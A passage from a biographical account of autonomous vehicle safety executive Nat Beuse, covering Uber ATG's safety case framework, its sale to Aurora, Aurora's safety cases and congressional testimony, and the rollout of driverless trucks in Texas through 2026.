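- **Trustworthy:** the organisation behind the vehicle deserves the public's trust.

The principles probably predate Beuse's arrival at Uber. Steve Kenner, Uber ATG's director of product safety engineering, presented all five at a government workshop on 25 June 2019, three weeks before Uber released the framework. In his slides (Kenner, 2019, in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*), he introduced them under the headings "Following DOT Guidance" and "A Principled Approach to Safety". Uber's main response to the Department of Transportation's guidance was the self-assessment it had published on 2 November 2018, a month before it confirmed Beuse's hire. If the principles come from that document, Beuse inherited them. The framework came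 out about eight months after he joined, when he may already have been head of safety, but it is unclear how much of it was his work.

Uber's fourth group of claims, on resilience, includes the claim that "potential harm from cyber intrusion is appropriately mitigated". A narrower claim beneath it is that wireless software updates minimize how long any vulnerability lasts. To support this under the method, Uber would need records of how quickly it discovered flaws, how long it took to write and test each repair, and how soon every car had installed it. It would also need evidence that the cars rejected updates from anyone but Uber.

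If Uber spent three days testing a repair and two days installing it across the fleet, its cars would remain vulnerable for five days after it wrote the repair. Cutting the testing to one day would reduce this to three, but would make the update more likely to contain a dangerous fault, perhaps in the braking software. The argument therefore also needs a claim that updates are safe to install, supported by tests of the whole driving system. Without that claim, Uber could meet the goal of fast updates by making its cars less safe.

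A safety case would have exposed a gap in the Tempe programme. Uber relied on an attentive operator to make up for the system's limitations, so the safety case would have had to include a claim that operators stayed attentive. The obvious evidence for that claim was in the camera recordings, which supervisors rarely watched.

A safety case requires much more of a developer than a general promise of safety, but it also fits self-certification, because the company writes the argument and decides whether the evidence is strong enough. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to evaluate developers' safety plans, and publishing a framework did not provide that outside check.

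### Objections from safety engineers

Specialists on a system safety mailing list discussed the framework within a week of its release. Martyn Thomas made the sharpest criticism in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"* (Thomas, 2019). He asked why Uber thought it had to "reinvent all this" instead of starting with the processes used by Airbus, Siemens and Boeing. He also thought Uber had avoided the hardest questions of how safe a car must be and what evidence would show, with very high confidence, that it was that safe. He wanted Uber to take one difficult goal, such as cybersecurity or a secure supply chain, and show in detail how it would meet it.

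Uber knew that the industry had not settled how safe a self-driving vehicle needed to be. A month earlier, Kenner's slides had listed "Defining How Safe is Safe" among the industry's challenges. The framework gave engineers an orderly way to collect evidence but did not specify how much evidence was enough.

Bruce Hunter partly defended the framework in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"* (2019). He pointed out that Uber had meant to publish only the first layers of the argument, and welcomed its decision to make them public. But he found critical elements missing from the cybersecurity goals, and warned that software updates could threaten safety as much as the intrusions they were meant to prevent.

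Another contributor to the discussion argued that a framework like Uber's has little meaning unless the company states the environment in which its cars will drive. Human drivers cope with a wide range of conditions, while an automated car is likely to manage only some of them. This objection is serious for a finished safety case that leaves out the environment, but less so for a framework, because the company can specify the environment when it selects claims for a particular case. Uber's one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, for instance, was much easier to describe than a whole city.

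Uber does not appear to have replied on the list. Beuse later conceded part of Thomas's point while at Aurora, telling Autonomous Vehicle International that safety cases were already common in aviation, nuclear power, medicine, and oil and gas. He argued that they were not yet the norm among self-driving companies but should be. His comments answer the charge that Uber claimed to have invented the method, but they do not explain why Uber wrote its own set of claims instead of adapting an existing one.

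UL, a safety testing and standards organisation, was also developing an industry-wide standard for automated vehicles, UL 4600, that would set out how to build a safety case. In August 2019, Uber ATG joined the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, in which Ford, General Motors and Toyota were already working on common safety practices. Beuse said he wanted to build on Uber's framework with the other members.

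### The sale to Aurora

Uber's investors had doubts about how long self-driving cars would take and how much they would cost. SoftBank, Benchmark and others spent months privately urging the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, to reconsider the strategy, according to Fortune (2020). Uber was also cutting expensive projects to try to make a profit in 2021.

On 7 December 2020, Aurora and Uber announced that Aurora would buy Uber ATG. SiliconANGLE (2020) gave the reported price as $4 billion, well below the unit's $7.25 billion valuation in 2019. Uber received a 26 percent stake in Aurora instead of cash, and also agreed to invest $400 million in the company. Khosrowshahi was to join Aurora's board.

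Aurora completed the purchase in January 2021, about three years before Uber had expected to finish the safety management system the NTSB had asked for. Beuse moved to Aurora with the unit and continued as head of safety.

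## Aurora, from 2021

Beuse was Aurora's Head of Safety in March 2021, when the company interviewed him for its website (Aurora, 2021). By August he was Vice President of Safety, the title he used when he explained the company's new safety case framework (Aurora, 2021). On 10 April 2023 he became its first Chief Safety Officer, reporting to Chris Urmson, the co-founder and chief executive.

The new post covered the company's safety strategies, policies, standards and programmes (Aurora, 2023). By October 2025 Beuse was also responsible for quality strategy. While at Aurora, he sat on the boards of two non-profit road safety groups, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and Lifesavers, and on federal advisory committees.

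### The safety management system

At Aurora, Beuse's team developed a safety programme that included a safety management system. An aviation specialist had led the work on such a system at Uber. In March 2021 Beuse said he was working on ways to gather safety information from across the company so managers could always see what risks existed.

Beuse described Aurora's safety system in written testimony to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in February 2022. It had four components: safety risk management, safety assurance, safety policy and safety culture. If a vehicle operator reports that a truck brakes late behind slow traffic, for example, risk management staff assess the danger and a Safety Review Board decides what to do. Safety assurance includes checking that the repair worked and catching lapses such as Uber's failure to watch its recordings of operators. The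 policy documents set out who is responsible for each step, and the culture programme trains people to report problems.

Any employee could ask Aurora to halt operations over a safety concern. Urmson was the "accountable executive", the person answerable for the safety of operations. Aurora also had a Safety Advisory Board of outside experts, including Jeff Runge, who had run NHTSA during Beuse's early years there, and Adrian Lund, a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The members were well qualified to find weaknesses, but Aurora chose them and they could only advise.

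### The safety case framework

Aurora published its safety case framework on 17 August 2021, releasing the top four levels of claims. The company said no other developer "currently operating in our industry" had shared one. That wording excluded Uber ATG, which no longer existed but had published a framework with the same five principles two years earlier.

Beuse said Aurora's version stood out because it applied to both trucks and cars, covered testing as well as the finished product, and included the whole company rather than just the vehicle. One claim is that Aurora measures and analyses safety performance indicators and uses them to monitor safety. Staff might support a claim with test results, peer reviews or audits.

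In *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, a paper for a 2023 vehicle safety conference, Beuse and his Aurora colleague Chan Lieu explained how the company used the framework. They described two main safety cases drawn from it, one for driving with a vehicle operator on board and one for commercial driving without an operator. They called the process of choosing claims "tailoring".

When a truck runs without an operator in the cab, Aurora drops the claims about hiring, training and certifying operators, and has to add claims about the tasks the operator used to do. The most important is that the truck can detect a fault and bring itself to a reasonably safe state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition.

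If a sensor fails at 65 mph, a trained operator can take the wheel, but a driverless truck has to detect the failure, determine what its working sensors still cover, and find somewhere to stop. Years of good supervised driving are not enough to justify removing the operator, who may have been responsible for some of that safety.

The paper also identified a gap in UL 4600, the industry standard for assessing the safety cases of automated vehicles. The standard deliberately excluded road tests of prototypes supervised by human operators, so Aurora, which was running such tests, wrote its own claims for them. The omission mattered because the Tempe crash had happened during such a test. Other guidance partly filled the gap, including a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium on selecting, training and overseeing operators.

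Beuse and Lieu wrote that each claim needed a single owner, but acknowledged that this was hard to arrange when several departments produced the evidence. They also expected regulators and the public to struggle with an argument based on hundreds or thousands of documents, so they recommended a report that summarised it.

They presented the loose wording of the claims as a strength. One claim is that Aurora continually reviews "prevailing industry best practices and standards" and documents its adherence. It does not name any standard, so Aurora can drop an outdated one without rewriting the argument. But this also makes the claim easier to satisfy, because Aurora decides which standards count. An outsider would need to see the supporting evidence to judge the claim, and Aurora had published only the claims.

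### Why miles driven do not prove safety

Some of Aurora's competitors cited the miles their vehicles had driven as a sign of progress on safety. Beuse objected that no test fleet could drive far enough to measure how often it killed people, and that any change to the hardware or software would mean starting again. He quoted the research organisation RAND, which had found that the distance needed could be hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles.

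The arithmetic supports his first objection. For a fleet that has had no fatal crashes, the distance needed to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below a given level is:

miles needed = −ln(0.05) ÷ death rate ≈ 3 ÷ death rate

RAND used a US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Showing that it is slightly safer would take far more miles.

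His second objection is too strong, because a small software change does not make all earlier driving worthless as evidence. Common problems, such as minor collisions and hard braking, also show up after far fewer miles than it takes to learn anything about deaths. Aurora's own claim about performance indicators depends on driving data. Miles driven are better seen as one kind of evidence within a safety case than as an alternative to it.

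In March 2021, Aurora asked Beuse how he would know that a system was safe enough. He replied that matching human drivers would mean nearly 40,000 deaths a year and that "we can and must do better," but he did not say how much better. Martyn Thomas had found the same omission in Uber's framework.

### The 2022 hearing and the case for binding standards

Beuse represented Aurora at the February 2022 hearing. His most direct opponent was Catherine Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. Her group had supported the tougher 40 mph crash test when he worked on the star ratings.

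Beuse asked Congress to confirm that the federal government regulates the design, construction and performance of automated vehicles, leaving states to handle matters such as licensing and operation on the road. Chase's group wanted much the same division. Beuse also wanted more uniform traffic laws. For example, some places require drivers to use a bike lane when turning right, while others forbid it.

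They disagreed about whether the existing federal rules were enough. Beuse told the subcommittee that Aurora was "a regulated company at all levels of Government". This was true in that NHTSA could order a recall of defective trucks, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration regulated Aurora as a trucking operator. But no federal standard specified how well an automated driving system had to drive, as he and Lieu acknowledged a year later. If Congress had stopped states from regulating performance before NHTSA wrote such a standard, no government would have set a minimum.

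Chase wanted Congress to set deadlines for binding standards on sensors, software, cybersecurity and other matters, and to have those standards in place before automated trucks went into service. A "vision test" would check that a truck detected and responded to vehicles, people and objects, and another standard would restrict it to the conditions its developer had designed it for. She also wanted developers to submit safety assessments for NHTSA to review, and warned of the danger of an 80,000-pound (36-tonne) truck governed only by voluntary guidelines.

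Beuse asked Congress to keep self-certification, with companies using safety cases to decide whether their vehicles were safe. This did not address Chase's point, because without a binding standard for automated driving, a company certifies the brakes and lamps against federal rules but judges the driving by its own standards.

Beuse did support several new rules that NHTSA and the trucking regulator had begun to draft, including a safety framework for automated driving. He asked that they set performance requirements without favouring a technology or business model. He and Chase disagreed mainly about timing, as Chase wanted the rules in place before deployment and he wanted companies to keep building their safety programmes while the agencies worked.

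Chase argued that if industry could work out how to build automated vehicles, the Department of Transportation could work out how to write standards for them. That does not follow, because building a system that usually drives well is a different problem from designing a repeatable test that separates safe systems from unsafe ones. A developer could also tune its software to a published test.

Even so, a modest test could have exposed a serious fault in Uber's car, which detected Elaine Herzberg in time to stop but failed to predict her path. The car might have passed a test of detection alone, but it would probably have failed one that required it to stop for someone crossing away from a crosswalk. Such a test would have given every company the same minimum to meet, though it would not have replaced a safety case.

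The two also differed over exemptions. Beuse saw them as a way to give regulators real-world data while they updated old rules, and Chase opposed granting them on a large scale. Aurora later had trouble with one of those rules, which requires a driver who stops a truck on a highway to put warning triangles on the road. A truck with no one aboard cannot do this. Federal regulators refused Aurora an exemption in December 2024, then in October 2025 allowed the company to use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

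### Whether to require safety cases

In their 2023 paper, Beuse and Lieu argued that every developer should share its safety case but that it would be "inadvisable" for governments to require one. They feared that a mandate would turn honest self-examination into "a check-the-box exercise".

In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and missed the hazard that destroyed it.

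Beuse and Lieu's account of safety cases in other industries cited Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people on an offshore oil platform in 1988. Cullen recommended that the law require operators to submit safety cases to a regulator, and Britain adopted the idea. Beuse had told Congress that safety management systems were mandatory in other forms of transport, and presented this as a sign of their rigour.

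The Nimrod case is a good reason to have capable reviewers, but a weaker one to leave the matter to companies. A developer with a poor safety case has the most to lose by publishing it, so voluntary disclosure is likely to miss the companies that most need scrutiny. Few developers had answered NHTSA's earlier request for voluntary self-assessments.

### The driverless launch

When Aurora promoted Beuse in April 2023, it expected to finish the work needed to close its first driverless safety case by the end of the year. Closing the case meant having enough evidence for every claim that applied to driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. Aurora missed the target. In October 2024 it postponed the commercial launch from the end of that year to April 2025.

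The delay was expensive. Aurora lost $208 million in the third quarter of 2024 alone, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). The delay is some evidence that the safety case constrained Aurora, because a company that treated it as a formality could have declared it closed on time. But the technology may have been late, in which case Aurora would have had to wait whatever method it used.

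Aurora published its *Driverless Safety Report* on 25 March 2025, the kind of public account of its approach that Beuse and Lieu had recommended. In April it closed the safety case, about 16 months after the original target, and began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks. Neither NHTSA nor Texas had to approve the launch.

Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the trucks and wanted someone there because they contained prototype parts. Aurora said the observer was not necessary for safety. It kept counting the trips as driverless because the system still did the driving.

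The request showed that Aurora's safety case had not persuaded PACCAR, which built the truck. It did not prove the safety case wrong, and PACCAR may have been protecting itself against liability. The approach Beuse defended did not require a regulator to review the safety case before the launch, and the most visible outside check came from a business partner.

### Operations through late 2026

Aurora added routes one at a time because a safety case applies to a particular environment. In autumn 2025 it began driverless runs from Fort Worth to El Paso, about 600 miles (970 km). Trucking Dive (2025) reported that Aurora was still validating the return trip. By then the company had five driverless trucks, which had covered more than 100,000 miles.

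The fleet reached ten trucks in December 2025, but Aurora cut it back in early 2026. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) attributed the cut to the need to validate new routes and prepare for a new generation of trucks. One of those routes ran more than 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. The trip takes about 17 hours at 60 mph, while US rules make a human driver rest after 11 hours at the wheel.

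The new trucks, built on a model from the manufacturer International, were meant to end the need for an observer. Aurora promised them for the second quarter in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and announced their launch in July. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that their hardware cost less and that Aurora had designed it to last a million miles.

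Aurora said in its second-quarter results that it expected to have a couple of hundred trucks by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Growth on this scale would be a much harder test of Beuse's safety programme than the first ten trucks, because a larger fleet would have more chances to meet rare hazards and would need more maintenance and remote support, all kept up to standard. Aurora also had a strong financial reason to expand quickly, as it had lost $270 million that quarter on revenue of $2 million.

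By June 2026 the trucks had driven 440,000 miles, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). That figure presumably includes only driverless miles, since Aurora had reported passing 250,000 of those in January. It is less than a six-hundredth of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, so even a perfect record over that distance would be almost no evidence about the risk of a fatal crash. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 200,000 miles a year, would need almost seven years to drive 275 million miles. By Beuse's own reasoning, the case for the trucks' safety still depended mainly on evidence that Aurora held.

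*The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, *Wall Street Journal*, October 2026) described Aurora's trucks in heavy traffic between Dallas and Houston. One truck let several cars in from a slip road, and another changed lanes to give room to a truck on the hard shoulder. The trucks could not sound their own horns, which Aurora said was unnecessary because they detected hazards early, though a horn can also warn a driver who has not seen the truck.

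By August 2026, Aurora was expanding beyond the southern states where it had started, and facing organised opposition. That month, Aurora and a rival, Kodiak, received California's first permits to test heavy automated trucks. Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, had sued to have the state's rules repealed, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

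Doug Bloch had argued the union's case at the 2022 hearing, where he testified alongside Beuse. He called human drivers a "much-needed safety net" when technology malfunctions, and doubted that retraining would make up for lost jobs. After a soup cannery in Sacramento closed, he said, one of the 700 Teamsters who lost their jobs took three years to retrain and find work as an ultrasound technician. Beuse had cited a federal study's forecast that drivers leaving the trade voluntarily would offset most job losses in long-haul trucking. Many current drivers would then avoid layoffs, but there would still be fewer driving jobs for people who came after them.
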